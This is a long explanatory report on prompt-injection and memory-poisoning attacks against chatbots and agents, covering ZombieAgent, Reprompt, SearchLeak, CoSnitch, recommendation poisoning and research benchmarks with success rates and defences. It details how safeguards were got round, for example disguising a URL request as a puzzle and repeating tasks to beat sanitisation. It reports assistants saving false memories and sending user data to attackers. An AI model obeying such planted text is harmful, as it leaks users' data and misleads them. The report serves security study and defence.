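The crawler's record helps show that an address does not contain private data. In a letter-by-letter leak, no single address contains private data, because the secret is in the order in which ChatGPT opens the addresses. OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks "through the URL itself", and says the rule does not make a page's content trustworthy. OpenAI applies the same mechanism to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

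Software would have to look at the whole series of requests to stop the remaining leak. It could limit how many pages ChatGPT opens on the instructions of a single email, or ask the user when ChatGPT starts opening dozens of similar addresses. A limit would make a long password much harder to steal, but three page openings would still be enough to leak a bank card's three-digit security code. Lockdown Mode restricts outgoing requests more broadly, and Willison reported that it was reaching personal ChatGPT accounts in 2026.

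### Radware's success rate and the reports of real theft

According to Radware's timeline, it sent OpenAI an improved version of the attack on 29 September with a "100% success rate". Radware reported this figure itself and doesn't say how many times it ran the test or which of the four demonstrations it used. The number of runs matters because an attack that works only 74% of the time would still succeed in all of ten attempts about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

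The number of trials is especially important for an attack with so many steps. If ChatGPT opened the correct address for each character 99% of the time, and mistakes were independent, it would leak a 16-character secret without an error in 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85% of attempts. At 95% per character, that would fall to 44%. Radware's figure also depends on what it counted as success, since an attacker might still guess the whole secret from a version with one wrong character. Bugcrowd independently reproduced the attack, which is evidence that it worked but doesn't show how often.

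Radware also had a commercial interest in the attack. It invited readers of its report to help test protection for AI agents, and later used ZombieAgent as an example of the danger in a product announcement. Its description of the mechanism is still credible, because Bugcrowd reproduced the attack and OpenAI fixed the flaw. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* repeats Radware's account of the four demonstrations but reports no tests of its own.

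The strongest claim of real harm comes from the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its entry, *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT*, states that "incidents of data theft had already occurred" before OpenAI's fix. A language model appears to have written the entry's summary, which is labelled "AI generated", and the page warns that its information does not represent the OECD's official views. Radware's report describes only the company's own demonstrations, and its press release says that the flaw "could expose" companies to data theft.

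The summary may have mistaken Radware's demonstrations for real thefts. Pascal Geenens, Radware's vice-president for threat intelligence, also said that attackers were "already exploiting" a blind spot, according to eWeek. He was talking about companies' general inability to see what AI agents do with untrusted content, and did not say that anyone had used ZombieAgent against a real user.

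## Links that tell an assistant what to remember

Researchers running tests planted all the false memories described so far. In February 2026, Microsoft's Defender security team reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant such memories in the chatbots of people who visited their websites. Microsoft (2026) calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning".

Most major chatbots let a link carry a ready-made prompt, which appears in the user's input box and may run immediately. Many websites put such a link behind a button labelled "Summarize with AI". Suppose Nora clicks this button on a post about tenancy deposits, on the website of a company that insures them. Her chatbot summarises the post, but the prompt also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. If the chatbot saves that, it may favour the company a month later, when Nora asks how to protect a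 deposit.

### Fifty prompts from 31 companies

Over 60 days, Microsoft reviewed links to AI assistants that appeared in email traffic. It found 50 different prompts meant to influence an assistant's memory for promotional purposes. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services, and one of the companies sold security products. A typical prompt was an instruction to summarize a page and remember the company as an authority on its subject. The most aggressive prompts also included whole passages of advertising.

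Microsoft traced the practice to freely available tools, including a software package and website plugins, which their makers promote as a way to "build presence in AI memory". With these tools, a company can try it without writing its own prompts.

The count is a poor measure of how common the practice is, because the researchers looked at links in email, although the buttons are mainly on websites, and do not say how many links they examined in total. They also report that every case involved a real business, not a hacker or scammer. That is largely because they were counting promotional prompts, and would not have included a link that told Nora's chatbot to remember a false bank account.

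The study also does not show that any attempt succeeded. Microsoft does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory, or whether a saved memory changed an answer or anyone's decision. Its example of a saved memory uses a fictional website, and its account of a finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical. Microsoft says that the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Even a saved memory might have little influence if the chatbot searched the web and found the company's competitors too.

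### Bookmarking or manipulation

In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, Casey Markee, a consultant to food and lifestyle bloggers, gives the marketers' side. He writes that hundreds of bloggers have experimented with the buttons. He condemns hiding instructions in a page to make a chatbot favour a website, but argues that a visible prompt is closer to a bookmark, because the user can read, edit or ignore it, and any memory it creates affects only that user's chatbot.

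The comparison to a bookmark works for a button labelled "Remember this site" if the chatbot waits for the user to press Enter. It is less convincing for the example Markee defends, a prompt that asks for a summary of a cod recipe and also tells the chatbot to associate the website with expertise in air fryer cod. A reader who clicks for a summary has not asked for that association, and if the prompt runs at once, she has no chance to remove it. A bookmark also does nothing until she opens it, whereas a memory can affect later answers without her noticing.

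Markee reports click counts for one well-known food blog, Leite's Culinaria. Visitors clicked the ingredient-substitution button 5,416 times and the summary button 745 times, but he does not say whether the buttons' prompts contained a memory instruction. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 to 1,835 between two five-month periods a year apart, though the blog had also added written summaries to its pages. Markee sees no evidence that the buttons increase citations by chatbots at scale.

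### A prompt in the user's own voice

Unlike an email such as EchoLeak's, a link works only if Nora clicks it. When she does, the model receives the attacker's text as if she had typed it, and gives it the extra authority it gives to a user's words.

Defences against text written by strangers can therefore miss a prompt that arrives in a link. Copilot's protections include what Microsoft calls "content separation", which distinguishes the user's instructions from external content, but a prompt from a link is treated as the user's. OpenAI's 2025 rule against saving a memory after ChatGPT had used a connected app would not have helped either, because the link involves no app. The prompt's wording is little help in detecting the attack, since users often have legitimate reasons to ask chatbots to remember things.

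The software around the model is better placed than the model to stop this, because it put the text in the prompt box and can record where the text came from. It can wait for the user to press Enter, or refuse to save memories from a prompt that arrived in a link. OpenAI partly took the first approach when it added protections against automatic submission after Tenable's report in 2025. Waiting for Enter is imperfect, because someone who expects a summary may not read a long prompt before submitting it.

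Companies can also look for these links in their own mail and Teams messages, because the prompt is part of the address. Microsoft supplies searches for links to AI assistants that contain words such as "remember". These searches suit the links from marketers, who state their whole purpose in the prompt, but may miss links from an attacker who keeps most of the instructions elsewhere.

### Reprompt

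In January 2026 the security company Varonis used the same kind of link to steal data in an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers (*Reprompt*, 2026). The victim clicked a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot ran the attacker's prompt in her signed-in session. Reprompt began as soon as the page opened, whereas EchoLeak took effect only when the victim asked a question.

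Copilot had two safeguards against sending data out. It usually refused to open a web address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive information from an address before opening it. Varonis got past the refusal by presenting the request as a puzzle that the user needed help with. The second safeguard covered only the first request, so Varonis had Copilot carry out each task twice. Copilot removed a test phrase from the address on the first attempt but sent it on the second.

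The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions. In separate replies, it requested the user's location, whatever Copilot had learned about her, and a summary of her last conversation. Anyone who inspected the original link would have seen only the first step. Copilot continued after the user closed the tab, which suggests that the data was sent from Microsoft's servers, as in ShadowLeak.

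Microsoft fixed the flaw that month, as TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) confirms. Varonis does not explain what Microsoft changed or describe any attack on a real user. It reports that Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses.

### SearchLeak

Five months later, Varonis found the same way into the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot. It has a search page for a company's emails, meetings and files, and a link to that page can contain a search term. In *SearchLeak* (2026), the search term was a set of instructions, and Copilot followed them, finding an email and writing its subject line into the address of an image.

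Microsoft had expected that an answer might contain a harmful image, so when Copilot finished writing, the page wrapped the answer in a code block to make the browser show the image's markup as plain text. But the page displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and the browser requested the image before the wrapping took effect.

The page's content security policy would have stopped the browser from contacting the attacker's server directly, but it allowed requests to Bing. Bing's image search would fetch a picture from an address in the request, so it passed the subject line on to the attacker's server. EchoLeak, which Microsoft had finished fixing a year earlier, had used the Teams service in the same way.

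In Varonis' example, the attack took only an email's subject line, but that line contained a login code. Varonis says the attack could also have reached calendars and company files.

According to Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), dated 4 June, Microsoft had already fully mitigated the flaw and customers did not need to do anything. The record marks it as not exploited but does not describe the fix. Microsoft labels the flaw "critical", yet gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, which is in the medium range. The US National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak 7.5 for the same kind of loss, and the click accounts for the whole difference. It lowers the mark for ease of exploitation from about 3.9 to 2.8:

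2.835 + 3.595 = 6.43, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5.

That deduction makes sense for an attack on one particular person, but it makes less sense for an attack on a company, where the attacker can send the link to many people. If 200 employees receive it and each has a 1% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

### CoSnitch

Varonis' *CoSnitch*, published in August 2026, describes a third attack, again on Copilot Personal, that combined a link with connected apps. By then, an ordinary link only filled in the prompt, and the user had to press Enter to run it. But an undocumented setting in the link's address made the prompt run automatically. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. In their tests, a link could make Copilot search a connected Gmail account and send data from it to an outside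 server.

Varonis also says such a link could poison Copilot's memory, but it demonstrated this with a web page instead. The user asked Copilot to summarise the page, and hidden text on it made Copilot save an instruction, as in Rehberger's work on ChatGPT two years earlier. In one example, the planted memory told Copilot that a software flaw posed no risk. The memory would remain until the user deleted it, even if they changed their password and signed out of every device, which is the usual response to a compromised account.

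Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft shipped the fixes about eight months later, on 18 August 2026. EchoLeak took five months to fix. Varonis has seen no evidence that anyone exploited CoSnitch.

### Whether criminals use memory poisoning

There appears to be no confirmed public case of a criminal planting a memory in a real user's chatbot. In late 2026 David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, said that memory poisoning was still mainly something researchers demonstrated, which gave organisations time to prepare. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* quotes him without figures, so this is an expert's impression. His view fits Microsoft's findings if he meant only criminals, since the companies Microsoft found were advertising. Kasabji also says real attacks could go unnoticed because they may involve no malware or stolen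 password for security software to detect.

In laboratory tests, MINJA, an attack presented at a 2025 research conference, stored its false records in more than 95% of attempts and achieved its aim in more than 70%. These results do not establish how well criminals would do. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports that a paper from January 2026 described the test conditions as idealised and the effect in realistic use as understudied.

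Attackers have started to use prompt injection that doesn't rely on memory. On 7 October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails carried hidden instructions for AI assistants. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* reports that the instructions could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox. The recipient might then open the attachment, which led to malware or password theft. Barracuda's real-world examples also include an invoice with hidden text that told the assistant to add a false task, which was to change a supplier's payment details. If Nora's chatbot put that task in her morning summary, she might pay the attacker the same day, and he would not need a planted memory or an outgoing channel. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, and the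 article does not report that any assistant followed the instructions or that anyone lost money.

The closest parallel to a planted memory is a malicious instruction file for a coding agent. Coding agents, which write and run software for a user, read standing instructions from a file in the folder where they work. Forever Security says it found a malicious one in a customer's downloads folder, disguised as engineering notes. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the file contained instructions to install malware and steal login tokens. Like a memory, the file would stay in place for later sessions until someone removed it. The researchers say they stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and they reproduced it with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. They do not know how the file reached the computer, but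 suspect that a compromised website made the browser download it.

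## An experiment on false memories that act in later conversations

Demonstrations such as SpAIware proved that a planted memory can affect later conversations, but a demonstration has to work only once. In May 2026 Pulipaka and colleagues used 700 pairs of documents and false memories to measure how often such attacks succeed against six models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

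The attacker in the experiment controls one document, cannot see the user's memories and takes no part in the later conversation. Suppose Nora gives her chatbot a surveyor's report and asks about damp. A passage in the report makes the chatbot save a false memory that she wants every signed lease copied to an outside archive. The chatbot answers her question, and nothing else happens until weeks later, when she asks it to file a lease. This version is one-click, though the same passage could reach the chatbot in an email or on a web page.

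### The three rates and the 700 tests

The attack can fail at three stages, and the researchers measured each one separately.

- The *injection rate* is the share of tests in which the system stores a memory with the attacker's meaning after reading the document.
- The *retrieval rate* is the share of planted memories that the system supplies to the model in a later conversation.
- The *adversarial usage rate* is the share of later conversations in which a supplied memory changes the model's answer or action in the way the attacker wanted.

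Each rate covers only the cases that succeeded at the previous stage, so the chance that the whole attack succeeds is the product of the three rates.

In 500 of the tests, the attacker wanted to change what the chatbot says, which the researchers call a behaviour goal. The false memory in these tests was a taste, an opinion or a personal detail, such as a favourite brand or an invented debt. The other 200 tests had action goals, which change what an assistant with tools does, for instance where it uploads a finished file. The documents came from 15 sources, including court rulings, news articles, patents, emails and computer code.

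The researchers looked for one reusable passage into which an attacker could insert any false memory, rather than writing a new attack for each document. One copy of the model Kimi-K2.5 wrote candidate passages, a second copy analysed the failures and suggested changes, and a smaller model stood in for the victim. This produced 30 candidates, and the researchers picked the best by testing them on two Claude models. Judging from a defence they later built against it, the passage reads as if the document has ended and the user has started typing a request.

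They also reworded each false memory so that a system that selects by similarity would be more likely to find it. A model wrote up to 100 versions of the memory *m*. Software then scored each version by its average similarity to *n* questions the user might ask later,

score(*m*) = (1/*n*) × [sim(*m*, *q*₁) + … + sim(*m*, *q*ₙ)],

and kept the highest-scoring version that another model judged to have the same meaning.

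### How often the models stored the memory

The researchers tested models that write their own memories and models paired with a second language model that manages memory. This memory manager received the user's question and the model's reply but never the document, so a false memory could reach it only if the model repeated it in the reply.

| Model | Behaviour goals, model writes | Action goals, model writes | Behaviour goals, manager writes | Action goals, manager writes |
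|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 80.4% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 75.0% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 13.6% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 54.2% | 59.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 78.8% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 86.4% | 82.5% |

The gap between GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 is wide for behaviour goals (99.8% against 64.2%) and much wider for action goals (91.5% against 6.5%). Some of the gap comes from the software around the models. The researchers rebuilt each company's setup, partly from leaked instructions. In their version of ChatGPT, nothing marks where an uploaded document ends, which helps a passage written to look like the user's next message. Their version of Claude puts the document inside labelled tags. When they gave GPT-5.5 the Claude or Gemini setup, it stored fewer false memories. Sonnet 4.6 still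 resisted most action goals in more permissive setups, so its training probably matters too.

Sonnet 4.6 was also the only model that often told the user about the attack. In the tests where it stored nothing, it openly refused the hidden request 41.9% of the time for behaviour goals and 61.2% for action goals. The other models usually answered the question and ignored the passage without mentioning it, so Nora would have no reason to distrust the surveyor's next report.

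A low injection rate may only mean that the attack was weak. An older attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review, succeeded in just 4.2% of the behaviour tests on GPT-5.5. The researchers developed their own passage entirely on behaviour goals, so a search aimed at action goals might achieve a rate higher than 6.5% against Sonnet 4.6. However, they chose the final passage by testing on Sonnet 4.5, and Sonnet 4.6, its successor, still resisted the passage better than any other model.

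With a separate manager, how often the false memory is stored depends heavily on the manager model. In a smaller test with 70 documents, Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the false memory 24.3% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 63.8%. The main results used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five managers tried, so the rates in the last two columns of the table are probably high for this design.

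The researchers also repeated some of the attacks on the companies' real websites. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The attacks had already worked in the laboratory, so these figures don't measure how often injection succeeds overall, and Claude's result is compatible with Sonnet 4.6 resisting 93.5% of action goals. Judging by these results, the rebuilt setups seem to have behaved much like the products. The researchers write that they checked support channels at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to share their findings. They mention no fix and no use of the attack outside their own tests.

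### Whether the memory came back and changed anything

Sonnet 4.6 stored so few action memories that the later stages needed a separate test. The researchers placed 400 false memories directly in the memory store, removed the document and started new conversations. They tested behaviour goals in chats of three to six turns, and action goals by having an assistant work with files in a simulated workspace built with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Half of the conversations were on a subject related to the false memory.

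| Goal | Later conversation | Retrieval rate, lowest to highest model | Adversarial usage rate, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Related | 90–95% | 42–85% |
| Behaviour | Unrelated | 3–8% | 0–6% |
| Action | Related | 94–98% | 60–89% |
| Action | Unrelated | 13–18% | 6–17% |

A false memory about leases would therefore usually come up when Nora files a lease and rarely when she asks for a recipe. Even when the memory was in the context window, it seldom affected an unrelated conversation. Pulipaka and colleagues explain that a false memory related to the conversation looks like a preference or working rule that a helpful assistant should follow. The assistant can file the lease as Nora asked and copy it to the attacker in the same task.

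The low rates for unrelated conversations may not hold for every kind of memory. Most of the paper's example memories concern a particular subject or task, whereas the SpAIware memory was an instruction to act in every reply.

They also depend on how the system selects memories. The retrieval rates in the table come from a model that read the whole store and picked what seemed relevant. When the researchers instead supplied the five memories most similar to the task, from a store of 40 to 60, the false action memory was among them in at least 98% of unrelated tasks. The researchers attribute this to wording, since action memories resemble the requests people make of an assistant. In a store with many genuine work instructions, the false one would have more competition. For behaviour goals, the rate was 3–6% with five memories supplied and 34–44% with fifteen.

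Memories meant to make a model send data out were among the hardest to plant. Once these memories were stored, however, every model acted on them more often than on any other type of action memory. The rate across related and unrelated tasks combined ranged from 44% for Sonnet 4.6 to 67% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Sonnet's usage rates require careful interpretation because the researchers tested it partly on memories it would not have written. When they asked it directly to save the action goals, it saved only 56.5% of them, and they used other models' wording for the rest.

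Language models judged whether each attack had worked. For action goals, their judgments matched those of human reviewers in 97.5% of cases. For behaviour goals, agreement was about 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, so those usage rates are less certain. They also include weak effects, as with GPT-5.4, which the false memory influenced in 42 of 200 conversations, strongly in 32 of them.

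### From the document to the action

For related action tasks with a separate memory manager, the three rates for Sonnet 4.6 multiply to about 3%, and those for DeepSeek V4-Pro to about 63%:

0.055 × 0.94 × 0.60 ≈ 0.03

0.825 × 0.95 × 0.80 ≈ 0.63.

Almost all of the difference comes when the system writes the memory. The DeepSeek assistant stored it 15 times as often, but its retrieval rate was nearly the same and its usage rate was only a third higher.

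These products are estimates, because the first rate comes from real injections and the other two from memories the researchers placed in the store. A false memory that gets past a cautious model is probably more plausible than average, and so more likely to work later. Pulipaka and colleagues therefore also followed individual attacks from start to finish on five of the models, leaving out DeepSeek. Between 3.0% and 66.0% of these attacks succeeded on related action tasks.

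| Model | Three rates multiplied | Attacks followed all the way through |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 35% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 60% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 51% | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 63% | Not tested |

The second column is higher for four models mainly because of how the memories got into the store. To judge from the injection rates, the models wrote their own memories in these runs, and the separate manager only retrieved them. The match for Sonnet 4.6 is partly luck. The model stored three of 100 false memories, and all three led to the attacker's action. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 1% and 9%.

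Sonnet 4.6 did much worse on behaviour goals. For related questions, 52% of attacks on it succeeded, compared with 41% on GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 stored nearly every false memory but often did not use them later, while Sonnet 4.6 stored fewer and used more of them. The highest rate was 74%, on Gemini 3.1 Pro. For unrelated conversations, no model's rate exceeded 5% on either type of goal.

All of these rates are for systems from the spring of 2026. The companies have since released newer models, and OpenAI and Anthropic have changed how ChatGPT and Claude write and supply memories. Each test used a single malicious document, so an attacker who reaches the same user repeatedly might do better. The researchers did not systematically test whether users would notice and delete a false memory, or whether recording where it came from would help.

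### Defences written into the prompt

The researchers tried four defences that add text to what the model reads, all in the setup where the model writes its own memories. The first was a short warning not to save anything based only on outside content. The second was a longer rule that an automated search had improved by analysing failed defences. It told the model to save a memory only when the user's own typed question asked for it. The third put markers around the document and added a reminder after it not to trust the content. The fourth combined the markers with the short warning.

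They then adapted the attack by searching for a passage again, this time with the defence switched on. The table gives injection rates for behaviour goals, with the original attack before the arrow and the adapted one after it.

| Model | No defence | Short warning | Optimised rule | Markers | Warning and markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0.0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
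| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

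With the optimised rule, the injection rate on Kimi-K2.6 was 6.2% against the original attack but 64.6% once the attack was adapted, even though the researchers had developed the rule partly on that model's predecessor. The rule is sensible, but the model still has to work out which words the user typed, and the attack is designed to confuse the model about this.

No defence worked well on all six models. Markers with a warning kept Kimi-K2.6 at about 3% but left DeepSeek V4-Pro above 50%, and the optimised rule did better on DeepSeek. A company that runs a single model could choose the defence that works best on that model. But the search for an adapted attack did not always find the strongest passage. With Sonnet 4.6 and the short warning, for example, the adapted attack was weaker than the original, and a real attacker could try both.

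The short warning and the optimised rule barely interfered with ordinary use. When users asked the model directly to remember something, it called the memory tool in all but one of 840 tests, and what it saved matched the request in 95% of them. None of these tests involved a document, so they do not show whether Nora could still have her chatbot remember a repair estimate from the surveyor's report.

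Another approach is to remove the passage before the chatbot reads the document. The best of five scanning models, Gemma-4-26B, flagged at least 99.9% of the altered documents and raised no false alarms on clean ones. It also located the passage in more than 95% of cases, so software could cut it out and keep the rest of the document. However, the researchers tested the scanners on 20 ready-made types of injection, not on an attack adapted to avoid them.

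### GhostWriter

The passage in *Hidden in Memory* has to persuade a model to save something. Many assistants save almost everything they read, which makes an attack easier. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested GhostWriter, an attack on such assistants, in *When Agents Remember Too Much*.

Their simulated office assistant processes emails and calendar invitations as they arrive, so the attack can plant a memory before the user asks for anything. In one example, an email claims that a colleague has a new address. The assistant stores the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The researchers tested 16 such scenarios, five times each, on five published memory systems. They ran each system with four models: Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Before the tests, each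 assistant built up memories from an invented working week.

On average, the assistants stored the false memory in about 98% of tests and acted on it in about 60%. The paper is not entirely clear on whether the 60% is a share of all tests or only of those in which the assistant retrieved the memory. If it is a share of only those tests, the whole attack would succeed about 55% of the time (0.98 × 0.94 × 0.60), even with the 94% retrieval rate that Torres and colleagues found for GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

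The 98% is not comparable with the injection rates in *Hidden in Memory*, because most of these systems had no reason to refuse a plausible email. The results for later use are easier to compare. In both studies the assistant acted on a related false memory more than half the time, although the attackers, tasks and models differed. GhostWriter's figures come from an experimental assistant and from smaller, cheaper models than those in ChatGPT or Claude, so they do not show how often the attack would work on a commercial product. All the tests used made-up data, and the paper describes no real victims.

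The wording of the email mattered most for detection. Torres and colleagues wrote each attack twice, once as a firm instruction and once as a polite request or plain statement of fact. GPT-5.4-mini, asked to look for prompt injection, caught 85% of the firm instructions but only 6% of the softer versions. A model trained to remove injections caught none of either. Aim Labs had exploited the same weakness in EchoLeak, whose email read like a request to its human recipient. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

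Torres and colleagues built their own defence, AM-Sentry, which has a model score each memory before the system stores it. Ordinary software then decides from the scores. The second of its three versions calculates

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin),

and stores the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. All the scores run from 0 to 1. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. A stranger's instruction therefore gets a vulnerability of 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the software rejects it. But contact details have a type score of only 0.1, so a stranger's email with a colleague's new address gets 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. If the model considers the address essential, the software stores it even with a trust score of zero, because its usefulness is 0.6. The formula thus has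 a gap for the very attack that the paper uses as its main example. On GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, this version still let in at least 70% of the false memories.

The strictest version rejects anything the model flags as able to redirect messages or leak information, and a second model checks whether an injection has manipulated the first. This version let in 15% of the false memories on average with three of the models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which handled the detailed checklist poorly. AM-Sentry can also screen memories as the assistant retrieves them. With screening at both stages, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% on Llama. The assistants' answers became only slightly less accurate.

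The attackers in these tests did not know about AM-Sentry. The optimised rule in *Hidden in Memory* also kept the injection rate on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2% until the attack was adapted to it.

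## Defences that check what enters memory

AM-Sentry scores each memory before an assistant stores it, but a check like this helps only if it covers every way text can reach the store. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four routes. One needs an instruction to remember something, but an attacker can use the other three to plant a false fact without giving the model any instruction.

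### Four routes into memory

The most direct way to plant a memory is with an explicit instruction. An email to Nora might tell her chatbot to remember that she prefers to skip two-factor login checks, and the chatbot would save this as her preference. SpAIware's web page worked this way.

The second route exploits the model's standing instructions about what to save. Developers often tell a model to save anything relevant or important, so the attacker only has to supply something that seems to qualify. For example, a document about a building's Wi-Fi might say that residents normally re-enter their passwords on a website that the attacker controls. The chatbot saves this as a useful fact about the network, and months later it sends Nora to that site to log in.

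The third route is automatic summarising. Some agents summarise a conversation when it fills the context window or ends, and keep the summary in long-term memory. Models tend to treat repetition as a sign of importance. Suppose Nora has her chatbot compare six boiler quotes, and one contractor's document repeats in several wordings that the council accepts only his certificates. The summary may keep that claim but leave out the prices. An attacker can also trigger the summary by making a document long enough to fill the context window.

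In the fourth route, an agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill. If a contractor's notes lead Nora's agent to copy an invoice to an outside address while filing it, the agent may save the copying as a normal step. Some agents also refine their procedures and treat every step that ran without an error as proven, so later versions build on the attacker's step.

### What MPBench measured

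The researchers built MPBench, a set of 3,240 tests, and ran it on two open-source agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. They did not test hosted chatbots such as ChatGPT.

MPBench's *attack success rate* is the share of tests in which the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase of it, ends up in memory. Among tests with a successful write, its *retrieval success rate* is the share in which the agent's answer or action in a later conversation reflects the planted memory, so it measures more than retrieval.

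| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: influenced a later conversation | Hermes: stored | Hermes: influenced a later conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repetition before a summary | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| False fact in ordinary prose | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
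| Invented record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Malicious step in a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

Across both agents, the average attack success rate was 50.46% and the average retrieval success rate was 41.05%. The averages describe neither agent well because the agents differ so much. For a false fact, multiplying each agent's two rates gives the chance that the whole attack works, which is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on Hermes.

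Both agents ran the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Hermes saves information more readily than OpenClaw and puts its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. Both features help it remember what its user wants, but they also help an attacker. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a tool to do so.

The rates may not carry over to other models or to live accounts. In the email, Slack and web tests, the researchers gave the agent the malicious text in a block labelled as untrusted, whereas a real agent would fetch it with a tool.

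### Why filters miss a false fact

A filter for prompt injection looks for signs of an attack, such as an order to the model or an attempt to override its instructions. The sentence about the Wi-Fi login contains neither and reads like any other line in a building manual. Only someone who knows the real login page can tell it is false.

The researchers tested four published filters on MPBench. PromptArmor in this table is a detection method that uses a large language model, not the security company of the same name that tracked changes in connected apps.

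| Filter | Caught: commands and repetition | Caught: false facts, records and procedures | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |

Retraining on examples of memory poisoning helped two of the filters. PIGuard then caught 47% of the attacks in ordinary prose, up from 18%, and CommandSans caught 43%, up from 28%. The share of harmless texts wrongly flagged fell from 45% to 8.7% for CommandSans but rose from 0.3% to 5.3% for PIGuard. Even at PIGuard's lower rate, a filter would wrongly flag about two of Nora's emails every three days if she received twelve a day, and it would still miss more than half of the attacks in ordinary prose. Adapting PromptArmor did not improve it.

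Other filters check how natural a text is. In *MemPoison* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues tested such a filter and one other defence against an attack on memory systems that extract and reword what they save. MemPoison plants a false claim that has no effect until a later question contains a trigger phrase. The phrase resembles the name of a person or place, because models usually keep names unchanged when they reword a text. The attacker also links the phrase to the false claim in one sentence, so that the system keeps them together. The attack succeeded in 77–95% of tests on three such systems.

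One defence was a filter that discarded memories with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability. At its strictest setting, it cut the MemPoison attack's success rate to 40%. It also discarded unusual but genuine memories, and the assistant's accuracy on ordinary questions was 71%, compared with 86% at the loosest setting. The other defence used a model to paraphrase each memory before storage and each question before retrieval, but MemPoison still succeeded in 77–89% of tests.

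### Asking the user first

Rehberger recommended in 2024 that ChatGPT ask the user before saving anything that might have come from a stranger. Asking would guarantee only that the user had a chance to see the memory. Nora would probably reject a memory with an instruction to copy all her leases to an unknown address, but she might well accept one that gave a false website for the council's deposit scheme if she had just asked how to register a deposit.

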